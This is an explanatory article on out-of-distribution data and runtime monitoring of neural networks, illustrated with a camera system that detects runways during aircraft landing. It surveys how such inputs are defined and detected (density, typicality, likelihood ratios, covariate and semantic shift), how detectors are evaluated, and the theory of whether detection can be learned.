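# Out-of-distribution data and neural networks: what the term means and why it is used to justify runtime monitoring

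## What a network is tested on and what a runtime monitor does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs of a different kind from the examples engineers used to train a neural network. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values until the program's outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers judge a network mainly by testing it on further examples. The test measures accuracy on inputs like those in the test, but not on others, such as pictures from a rain-streaked lens or speech in a language missing from the training recordings. A widely proposed safeguard is a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the network while the system operates and accepts or rejects each input or prediction.

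Aviation offers a well-documented example: a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land.

### From collected images to use in flight

Airliners already carry equipment for fully automatic landing. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) explains that crews use it only in bad weather, because it is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour. In good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway, and a camera system could take over part of that work. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design. First, a network draws a box around the runway. The second stage crops the image to that box and locates features such as the runway's four corners. The third computes the aircraft's position and orientation from those points, which can be done with ordinary geometry.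 If the first stage misplaces the box, the results of the later stages will be wrong too.

Training the first stage takes thousands of labelled pictures, and public images taken from the front of a landing aircraft are scarce. Ducoffe and colleagues made most of theirs with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery. Someone records the geographic coordinates of a runway's corners once, and software projects them into every rendered view, so each image comes with its label. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 airports absent from the training set, and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. The main task is restricted to daylight and clear weather.

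Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the synthetic images to adapt YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. They trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways and held out 1,458 images of five other runways to guide development. They split the data by runway because pictures of the same runway are nearly alike, so a random split would have put close copies of the training images in the held-out set and made the detector seem more accurate than it was. Bougacha and colleagues similarly reserve half of the airports in their newer set of about 110,000 images for testing.

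Dario and colleagues ran their final test on 2,212 images of 79 further runways. A box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 0.7 of the area the two covered together. An image counted as an error if the network missed even one runway or produced even one spurious box. By this strict standard, the network failed on about 20% of the images.

During a flight, nobody checks the network's outputs against correct answers. The crew has the boxes the network predicts and its score from the test. Applying that score to the next landing assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the test images.

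### Dataset, distribution and support

A dataset is a finite list of examples. Engineers assume those examples came from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which describes how likely each possible input is. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it.

Software generated the runway images, so the rule behind some of their properties is known. For example, the lateral path angle measures how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. Bougacha and colleagues drew this angle uniformly between −3° and 3°, taking ten images in each of three segments of the approach to each runway. The thirty angles drawn for each runway are part of the dataset, the uniform rule is the distribution, and the interval from −3° to 3° is its support. An angle of 2.713° may well be missing from the dataset, though it is as likely as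 any other angle in the interval, whereas 5° lies outside the support, so the rule never produces it. For the older images, Ducoffe and colleagues added bell-shaped random noise to the middle of each range, which made positions near the edge possible but improbable compared with positions near the centreline. Being absent from the data, being improbable and being impossible are therefore separate properties, and "out of distribution" can refer to any of them.

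No such rule exists for whole images. The tarmac, fields and light in LARD 2.0 depend on what imagery was available for 260 large airports, which remained from a list of the 300 busiest after the team dropped those with poor pictures. A single distribution behind all these images is an idealisation, and engineers only ever have the examples. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the boundary of the in-distribution domain fuzzy. It notes that researchers work around this by convention, treating the held-out test split as in-distribution (ID) and some other collection of images as OOD data.

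The assumption that carries a test result over to operation is that training examples, test examples and operating inputs are all independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, write out the step that depends on it. Let h be the trained network, x an input, y its correct answer, and ℓ a penalty, for instance 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. For m test examples,

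E[ℓ(h(x), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The left side is the average penalty over everything the distribution can produce, which nobody can measure. The right side is the average penalty over the test set. If the 2,212 runway images were independent draws, the 20% error rate would be accurate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. They are not fully independent, since there are about 28 images per runway, so the true margin is wider.

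The "identical" half of the assumption is also doubtful here, even before deployment. Dario and colleagues removed about 36% of the training images because the aircraft's position or angle fell outside the planned approach, but they left such images in the test set. Their 20% was therefore measured on a mixture somewhat unlike the training data. Shafaei and colleagues point out that once operating inputs come from a different source altogether, the test error alone no longer limits how bad the outputs can be. They add that an input from the right distribution can still produce a wrong answer, because ordinary test errors occur on such inputs.

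### How a monitor accepts or rejects

Engineers usually fit a monitor to the network's training set, without examples of the inputs it is supposed to detect. In operation, the monitor works in four steps.

1. An image arrives from the camera.
2. The monitor computes a score, a number for how unusual the image is. A very simple score is the distance of the image's brightness from the values common in training; Dario and colleagues use brightness as one of four such properties. Other scores come from inside the network or from its output.
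3. The monitor compares the score with a threshold that engineers fixed beforehand, for example at the point beyond which only the most extreme 1% of training images lie.
4. If the score is within the threshold, the runway box passes to the next stage. If it is beyond, the monitor withholds the box, and a fallback takes over, perhaps a warning to the pilot or a switch to another instrument.

Some monitors examine the image before the network runs, and others examine the network's output afterwards.

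A monitor can fail in two ways. It can let an error through, as when the network mistakes a stretch of motorway for the runway, the monitor's score looks normal, and a false position reaches the guidance computer. It can also reject a correct output, as when the light is slightly dim but the box is in the right place, and the crew loses a working instrument in the middle of an approach. Each needless rejection reduces what safety engineers call availability, the system's readiness to deliver correct service. Moving the threshold makes one kind of failure rarer and the other more common. At one extreme, a monitor that rejects every image lets no errors through but leaves the aircraft without a landing system.

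### Ten images and two measures

Published comparisons of OOD detectors instead mostly measure how well the scores separate ID inputs from OOD inputs. Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten runway images, five taken in clear daylight and five at night, where a higher score means a more unusual image.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images (clear daylight) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Five OOD images (night) | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

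The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right detections against the share of wrong ones as the threshold varies. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to compute by hand. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. The ten images form 25 night-daylight pairs, and the night image scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, night images scoring 5 and 6 are paired with a daylight image scoring 7. AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

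*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists FPR@95 among the standard measures. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass. With only five daylight images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 7. The night images with scores 5 and 6 then pass too, and FPR@95 is two out of five, or 40%. The name confuses many readers because "positive" here means in-distribution, so a "false positive" is an unusual image that the detector accepted, the reverse of a false alarm.

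The same detector thus has an AUROC of 0.92 but passes 40% of night images. Hendrycks and Gimpel call an AUROC above 0.9 excellent on a rough scale that they describe as debatable. A pilot may not consider a detector excellent if it passes that many night images.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are in service. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images will reject about 50 ID images for every OOD image it receives.

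AUROC and FPR@95 also don't depend on whether the network's outputs are correct. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in the images with scores 3, 9 and 10. With the threshold at 7, the monitor rejects the images with scores 8, 9 and 10. It stops two errors, lets the error at 3 through and withholds a correct output at 8. Both metrics would be the same if the network had been right on all ten images.

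### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than modern deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the trouble industrial users had in demonstrating that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. The paper relates an input's degree of novelty to the reliability of the output, and tests a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with being the first to estimate how likely each input is under the training data and reject those that fall below a threshold.

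Two decades later the concern reappeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which devotes a section to robustness when the distribution changes. Its example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy speech but often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of the team had seen this happen. The high confidence is dangerous because a user who relies on it gets no warning of the errors.

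Hendrycks and Gimpel turned the concern into a benchmark. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection"; Yang and colleagues date it to 2017, the year Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper was published at a conference. Their paper covers two tasks, predicting whether a classifier will get a test example wrong and predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. For the second task, they reused existing datasets. They fed photographs of scenes to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used the probability the network assigned to its top answer as the score. The AUROC was 95%. With the same score, the AUROC was only 61% for a network that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and then given weblogs.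 They attributed the lower result to the weblogs' resemblance to newswire, which shows how much a detection result depends on the choice of OOD data.

### A foggy runway at night

Suppose the landing camera takes a picture of a runway at night, in fog. A data scientist could call the picture OOD because the training images show only clear daylight. A certification engineer could call it OOD because it falls outside the operational design domain, the written set of conditions under which the system is supposed to work, which here excludes darkness and fog. Someone reviewing the flight afterwards might call it OOD because the network drew the box in the wrong place, which puts the picture outside the model's scope, the set of inputs on which that network is correct.

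These judgements can differ. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their daylight test images, the error rate rose from 20% to 29% at the heaviest setting, so the network still handled about seven in ten foggy images correctly. If the manufacturer changed the operating conditions to include fog and darkness, the picture would meet them but would look no more like the training images than before.

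## Out-of-distribution as improbable under the training data

Taken literally, "out of distribution" means not drawn from the probability distribution behind the training data. The term can describe a collection of pictures or a single picture, such as the one of the foggy runway at night. Standard statistical tests can settle many questions about collections. For a single picture, researchers use several definitions, which disagree even in cases simple enough to work out by hand.

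### A difference between two populations

Under the broadest definition, new data are OOD when the distribution of inputs in use, P_test, differs from the training distribution, P_train. A two-sample test checks for such a difference by comparing a batch of examples from each.

Suppose an airline compares the average brightness of 400 pictures taken in service with that of 400 training pictures. Brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the new pictures are on average 3 units darker. If both batches came from one distribution, a gap this large would occur less than once in ten thousand comparisons, so the airline can conclude that the populations differ. The calculation assumes independent pictures, so the airline has to collect them over many landings. Finding no gap would not show that the populations are the same, because a small batch can miss a real difference and a test of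 average brightness can't detect a change that leaves the average where it was.

A clear difference between the batches does not show which individual pictures are out-of-distribution. A picture 3 units darker than average is ordinary, since about three quarters of the training pictures are at least that far from the average. If the airline flies more often to one of the training airports, the proportions change, so P_test ≠ P_train even though every picture could have appeared in training. If one landing in ten takes place at night, the night landings make the populations differ, while the other nine tenths are as before.

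Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that ambiguous use of the term lets people believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. In its place they distinguish four types of OOD data, which the landing camera can illustrate:

- **Transformed distributions** result from a change applied to the original data, such as artificial fog laid over every daylight picture.
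- **Related distributions** come from another source that has something in common with the first, such as runways in a region missing from the training set.
- **Complement distributions** cover what the original distribution leaves out, such as motorways and harbours with no runway in view.
- **Synthetic distributions** consist of inputs that somebody constructs, such as rectangles of random coloured pixels.

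All four satisfy P_test ≠ P_train, but they call for different responses. A landing system should keep working in light fog, but it has no correct box to draw on a rectangle of random pixels. A detector that recognises random pixels perfectly may still miss the motorways. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers mostly evaluate detectors on a standard group of datasets that differ from the training data in arbitrary ways.

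### Outside the support, outside the convex hull

A runtime monitor has to judge inputs one at a time. *TSRE* (2025), a paper proposing a new detector, treats each judgment as a single-sample hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the input is ID and the test statistic is the monitor's score. The null hypothesis does not determine which statistic to use, and each choice amounts to a different definition of OOD.

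The strictest choice is to call an input OOD only if it lies outside the support. This works well for the path angle in the rendered runway images because its limits are known. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) points out a mathematical advantage as well, that re-expressing the data in other units or coordinates never moves an input into or out of the support. But for many distributions, no value lies outside the support. Under a bell curve, every number is possible, even one 50 standard deviations from the mean. And for whole images, we can't tell from the examples where the support ends.

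Researchers can compute the convex hull of the training points and use it in place of the unknown support. The hull consists of all weighted averages of those points. For points on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest; for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be less reliable.

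Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is already about 11 trillion points. Even a small 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value.

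The number of points needed can grow exponentially even if the data occupy a much simpler region of this space, as real images might. The team found this with points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. They then measured how many test pictures fell inside the training hull after a trained network had converted each picture into 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR-10 test pictures were inside. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30.

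Yet networks classify most of these test pictures correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is no indicator of how well a network will do. A rule that rejected every input outside the hull would be useless, because it would reject nearly every ordinary input. It would also accept some strange ones, such as the average of two runway pictures, which lies inside the hull by definition but is a double exposure that no landing camera would record.

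Distance from the hull is more informative. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that all CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, the farthest by about 3,500 units. By comparison, the hull is 13,621 units across, and two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. Random points would lie much farther out. Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which ordinary test images require, from extrapolation beyond the scope of the training set, and connects only the latter with OOD detection. The paper draws no exact line between the two, partly because the pixel distance between images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. For example, moving a cat across the frame changes many pixels, but the image still shows a cat.

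### Low density and the likelihood ratio

A third definition uses the probability density p(x), which measures how concentrated the training distribution is around x. An input x is OOD if p(x) falls below a threshold. Bishop's 1994 proposal is based on this rule, which matches the intuition that a detector should reject inputs that are rare in training.

Two bell curves used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) show the difficulty. The training data come from N(0,1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other data come from N(2,1), the same curve centred on 2.

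| Input x | Density under N(0,1) | Density under N(2,1) | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 2.7 |

As a density threshold rises, it rejects −3 well before 1.5, even though −3 is about 3,000 times likelier under the training distribution than under the other one. The input −3 is an outlier, meaning a rare sample from the training distribution. The input 1.5 is common in training but 2.7 times likelier under the other distribution.

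The column on the right is the likelihood ratio, p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the training density. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives exp(2x − 2), which increases with x and equals 1 at x = 1. The density p(x) peaks at zero and falls in both directions. The inputs −1.5 and 1.5 have the same density, but their ratios are 0.007 and 2.7, so p(x) alone does not determine the ratio.

If each rule may reject 5% of training-like inputs, the density rule rejects everything below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 52% of the inputs from N(2,1), while the ratio rule rejects everything above 1.64 and catches 64%. Their AUROCs are 0.86 and 0.92. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that the ratio test misses the fewest OOD inputs of all tests with the same rate of wrong rejections.

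The ratio also leads directly to the probability that an input is OOD, once somebody supplies α, the share of OOD inputs in service:

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · ratio))

If one input in a thousand is OOD, then the probability that 1.5 is OOD is only 0.3%, despite its ratio of 2.7. A commenter on the forum post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* suspects that people reason similarly in everyday use of the term, calling an event OOD when it is so unlikely that another explanation becomes more probable, as when a long run of sixes suggests that a player is cheating.

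Another defect of density is that it depends on how the engineer expresses the data. If the training pictures show the runway from distances spread evenly between 1 and 4 kilometres, every picture has the same density when measured by distance. If the engineer instead describes the same pictures by the runway's apparent width, which is inversely proportional to distance, the far views crowd together at small widths, and a picture from 4 kilometres has 16 times the density of one from 1 kilometre. A density threshold could then reject the near views, although the pictures are the same. In the ratio of two densities, the conversion factor multiplies both and cancels, as Li and colleagues note.

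### Outside the typical set

In high dimensions, the inputs with the highest probability density may be ones that practically never occur. A draw from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent values from N(0,1). The density is highest at the centre, where all 1,000 values are zero. A draw's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √1000, or 31.6, and rarely differs from it by more than 2. The density at the centre is e^500 times the density at that distance, a factor with more than 200 digits. But the region near the centre has so much less volume than the region around 31.6 units out that practically no draw lands near the centre.

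*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by Nalisnick and colleagues, illustrates this with images. If a Gaussian distribution over images is centred on plain grey, the all-grey image has the highest density, yet images drawn from the distribution never resemble it. A density threshold would still accept the all-grey image.

The remedy they consider comes from information theory. An input's information content is −log p(x), and its average over the distribution is the entropy H(p). The typical set contains the inputs whose information content is close to that average:

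|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

Under the typicality definition, an input can be OOD because its density is too high as well as too low. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the entropy is about 1,419, while the information content at the centre, where the density is highest, is about 919. The gap of 500 is about 22 times the standard deviation of the information content between draws, so the centre is atypical. *SCOPED* (2025), which develops a detector for diffusion models, defines OOD points as those that are not typical.

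The definition has its own weaknesses, because information theorists devised it for long sequences of draws. The typical set is guaranteed to hold nearly all the probability only when the sequence is long enough, but a monitor that judges one input at a time has a sequence of length one. For a single draw from N(0,1), the information content equals the entropy at −1 and 1, and any ε below 0.5 excludes zero, the value with the highest density. Applying the definition to a single image requires treating its many dimensions as a substitute for a long sequence.

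Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the Gaussian example, the all-zero point is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every draw. The formal definition favours distance, but only because it relies on p(x), so it depends on the coordinate system just as p(x) does.

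### Generative models and the house numbers

Density has also failed to work on real images, which makes these difficulties harder to dismiss. To estimate density, researchers train a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of its training images well enough to produce new ones. Some kinds can also compute a density for any image. One is the normalising flow, which turns random noise into images by reversible steps.

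In an experiment published in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, and then tested it on new pictures from CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers. The researchers found the same kind of result with several other pairs of datasets. To explain the SVHN result, they argued that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation.

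Zhang and Wischik reproduce the effect with a perfect model in one dimension. If the training data come from N(0,1) and the other data from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the other data fall where the training density is highest. Their average log density under the model is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the house-number result is not a paradox and needs no explanation specific to deep learning. For real images, however, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in the estimated densities cause the failures. The one-dimensional example proves that a perfect model can fail in this way, but not how much of the failure on photographs has that cause.

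Li and colleagues found in three experiments that improving the model does not reliably improve detection. In the first, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the internal features of a trained classifier. The mixture was a sum of bell-shaped clusters, one for each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then worsened the fit by gradually replacing the measured spread of the clusters with a generic one. As the fit to ImageNet got worse, the model got better at detecting pictures of other classes. In the second experiment, they trained flows of various sizes on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows with the poorest fit detected them badly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

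The third experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it in stages. Its training loss served as an approximate measure of density. After training on ImageNet, the model detected pictures of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection fairly well but failed to detect close-ups of textures. It often reconstructed the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

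The two-curve example shows why a model that fits the training data more closely can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Suppose an engineer scores inputs by their density under a model N(μ,1) and can choose any μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the training data exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.86. If μ is moved far enough to the left, the model no longer describes the training data, but its density falls as x rises and so ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio does. AUROC then climbs to 0.92. The shift helps only because the OOD data lie to the right, which an engineer with only training data would not know.

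A model can also describe its data at the wrong level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that captures the frequency of each breed will assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than it assigns any cat. The breeds are irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that.

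### Attempts to repair the method

Zhang and Wischik argue that these failures are a reason to use the ratio properly. Since the true distribution of OOD inputs is unknown, they suggest choosing a stand-in for it, and show that many published methods already do. Bishop's density threshold is a ratio test with a constant stand-in, as if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible images. This also explains why the threshold depends on the choice of coordinates, because inputs spread evenly over distance are not spread evenly over apparent width. Ren and colleagues instead used training images corrupted with the aim of destroying their content but preserving their background. Serrà and colleagues used the size of an image after compression, because generative models tend to give simple images high densities. Others trained a second model on a large, varied collection of photographs.

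The ratio is optimal only for detecting data from the distribution in its numerator, and a substitute for that distribution may work well for one kind of OOD data and badly for another. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested the compression method with a current type of normalising flow, using house numbers as the OOD data. The method raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 for a flow trained on the celebrity faces. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

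Their own method runs a normalising flow backwards to turn an image into noise, instead of using density. If the flow is accurate, an ID image of 3,072 values becomes 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from N(0,1). One image therefore supplies a large sample, which makes a single input easier to judge. The method tests whether the spread of the numbers follows the bell curve and whether neighbouring numbers are related. The score is the more extreme of the two results. Setting the threshold for a chosen rate of wrong rejections requires only held-out ID images.

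The AUROCs below are for flows trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Density | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The noise test nearly solves the house-number case, which made the problem famous. On faces and fog it beats the alternatives but still ranks about a third of the pairs wrongly. Typicality fixes the house-number result but does worse than guessing on faces and fog. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because looking for densities that are too high or too low can't separate ID and OOD images whose densities are similar. Typicality also flagged CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds as the most unusual. *The Signal in the Noise* reports a related fault in the noise test, since the flow has trouble turning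 large plain areas into proper noise even when the picture is ID.

Resizing images can make a detector's AUROC misleadingly high. In the face experiment, the CelebA photographs are larger than the CIFAR-10 pictures, so one set has to be resized. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces. With an earlier detector, Heng and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces. Enlarging had blurred the pictures, and the blur was easy to detect.

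### What training data alone can teach

Every method described so far assumes something about what OOD inputs look like, either through a stand-in distribution or through the choice of statistic. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm could succeed without such an assumption. The algorithm receives only labelled ID examples. It succeeds if, as the number of examples grows, its error approaches the lowest error that its class of models allows, for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

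They proved that no algorithm can do this if the combinations are unrestricted, and the obstacle arises where ID and OOD data overlap. For example, suppose the training data again come from N(0,1) and OOD inputs are as common as ID inputs. If the OOD inputs come from N(2,1), the best rule is to reject everything above 1, which misclassifies 16% of ID inputs and 16% of OOD inputs. If they come from N(−2,1), the best rule is to reject everything below −1, with the same error rates. The training examples are the same in both situations, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule to use, however many it has. Rejecting on both sides catches 84% of OOD inputs in either situation, but it doubles the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected to 32%.

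Separation between ID and OOD data does not by itself guarantee that a model can learn to detect OOD data. Fang and colleagues proved that this learning is still impossible for separated distributions when the number of possible inputs is infinite and the class of models has limited flexibility. They also proved that it is possible in some cases, for instance when the data are separated, the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of models is rich enough. Possible digital images of a given size are finite in number, since each colour value is one of 256 levels. But there are 256^3072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result does not guarantee that a dataset of realistic size is enough.

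*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) extends the theory to transformers, the design behind most language models, under several restrictions on the distributions, such as no overlap or a single fixed dataset. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes the earlier theory as highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice, and relaxes the definition of learning. The uniform standard requires one number of examples to be enough for every distribution considered. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard, which lets the number depend on the distribution. An engineer who relies on such a result knows that some amount of training data is enough, but can't calculate the amount beforehand because it depends on the distribution that the data are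 supposed to reveal.

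## Out-of-distribution as a new class or a changed appearance

Most researchers who test OOD detectors avoid estimating densities and instead sort unfamiliar inputs by whether the content has changed or only the appearance. Fog over a runway changes the appearance of something familiar. A sign missing from a road-sign classifier's training data is new content.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

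The training distribution covers pairs of an input x and its correct label y, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and P(y|x) is the rule that links an input to its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Fog changes P(x) if the training pictures show only clear weather, but it doesn't change P(y|x), because a person marking the runway would still draw the box in the same place. The foggy picture therefore still has a correct label, and the network may well predict it.

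Semantic shift is a change in the content of the inputs, usually the appearance of a class that was not in the training data. For example, a network trained to classify forty kinds of road sign might receive a picture of a forty-first. All forty of its possible answers would be wrong, so the best outcome is to reject the picture.

Researchers disagree on the formula for semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) writes it as a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, in which new classes appear. It has to specify new classes because P(y) also changes when a car drives from a town where 70% of signs are speed limits to one where 30% are, even though the network has trained on every type of sign in both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a change in label frequencies "label shift" if the pictures for each label still look the same. It uses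 "concept shift" only when the definition of a label changes.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed. Read literally, this includes an authority giving an old sign a new meaning but excludes the forty-first sign, whose pictures change P(x) too. As Yang and colleagues note in their survey, a shift in P(y) naturally causes one in P(x). Wang and colleagues then give a looser definition, which distinguishes attributes that determine the class, like the symbol on a road sign, from those that can vary without changing it, like the lighting.

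In practice, most researchers call an input ID if its correct label is among the training classes and OOD if it is not. Unlike a comparison of two populations, this rule applies to single pictures, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The rule requires the correct label, so researchers can use it to build a test set, but a monitor can't use it at runtime.

The list does not fit the landing camera well. Its network has one class, runway, and should draw no box around a motorway. Drawing no box was already a possible response in training, so the motorway is not a new class in the way the forty-first sign is.

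### Inputs that are hard to place

Covariate shift assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input's appearance changes. A runway is still visible in light fog, but thick enough fog turns the picture into a grey rectangle, and a person who saw only that picture could not tell whether it contained a runway. A benchmark that makes foggy pictures from clear ones would still label it as a runway, because the label comes from the clear original.

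It can also be unclear whether an input belongs to a new class or is an unusual member of a known one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. According to the labels, the cat is a new class. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which also fits the training data. In that case, the cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal and has a correct answer.

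The survey by Yang and colleagues counts adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail, as covariate shift because the correct label stays the same. Such a picture may look unchanged to a person, but the network can fail on almost all pictures altered this way. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) attacked an image classifier and reduced its accuracy from 85.3% on ordinary pictures to 0.4%.

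They also point out that a picture can contain two known classes. If a classifier has to choose one label for a picture of a dog sitting next to a cat, neither "dog" nor "cat" is right by itself. A system that looks for dangerous objects could label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and treat it as safe.

### Five related tasks

Several research communities worked on similar problems under different names. The survey by Yang and colleagues, first posted in 2021 and published in 2024, places five tasks in one scheme and distinguishes them by which kind of shift the detector should find, whether the familiar data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether all the data are available from the start.

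| Task | What the detector should find | Must the system also classify familiar inputs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a defined normal state, in appearance or content | No | Scratched products on an assembly line |
| Novelty detection | Classes missing from training, often as material for further learning | No | New objects in planetary exploration |
| Open-set recognition | Classes missing from training | Yes | Training on six digits, testing on all ten |
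| OOD detection | Usually classes missing from training | Usually | Training on CIFAR-10, testing against house numbers |
| Outlier detection | Items unlike the majority of a given collection | No | Cleaning a dataset before training |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are almost the same task, differing mainly in how researchers build the tests. For open-set recognition, they split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while for OOD detection they keep all the classes of one dataset as known and take the OOD examples from other datasets. The density methods in the previous section are an exception to the scheme because they can work without a classifier.

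*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) draws these boundaries differently. It assigns semantic shift to OOD detection and covariate shift to anomaly detection, whereas anomaly detection covers both in the scheme above.

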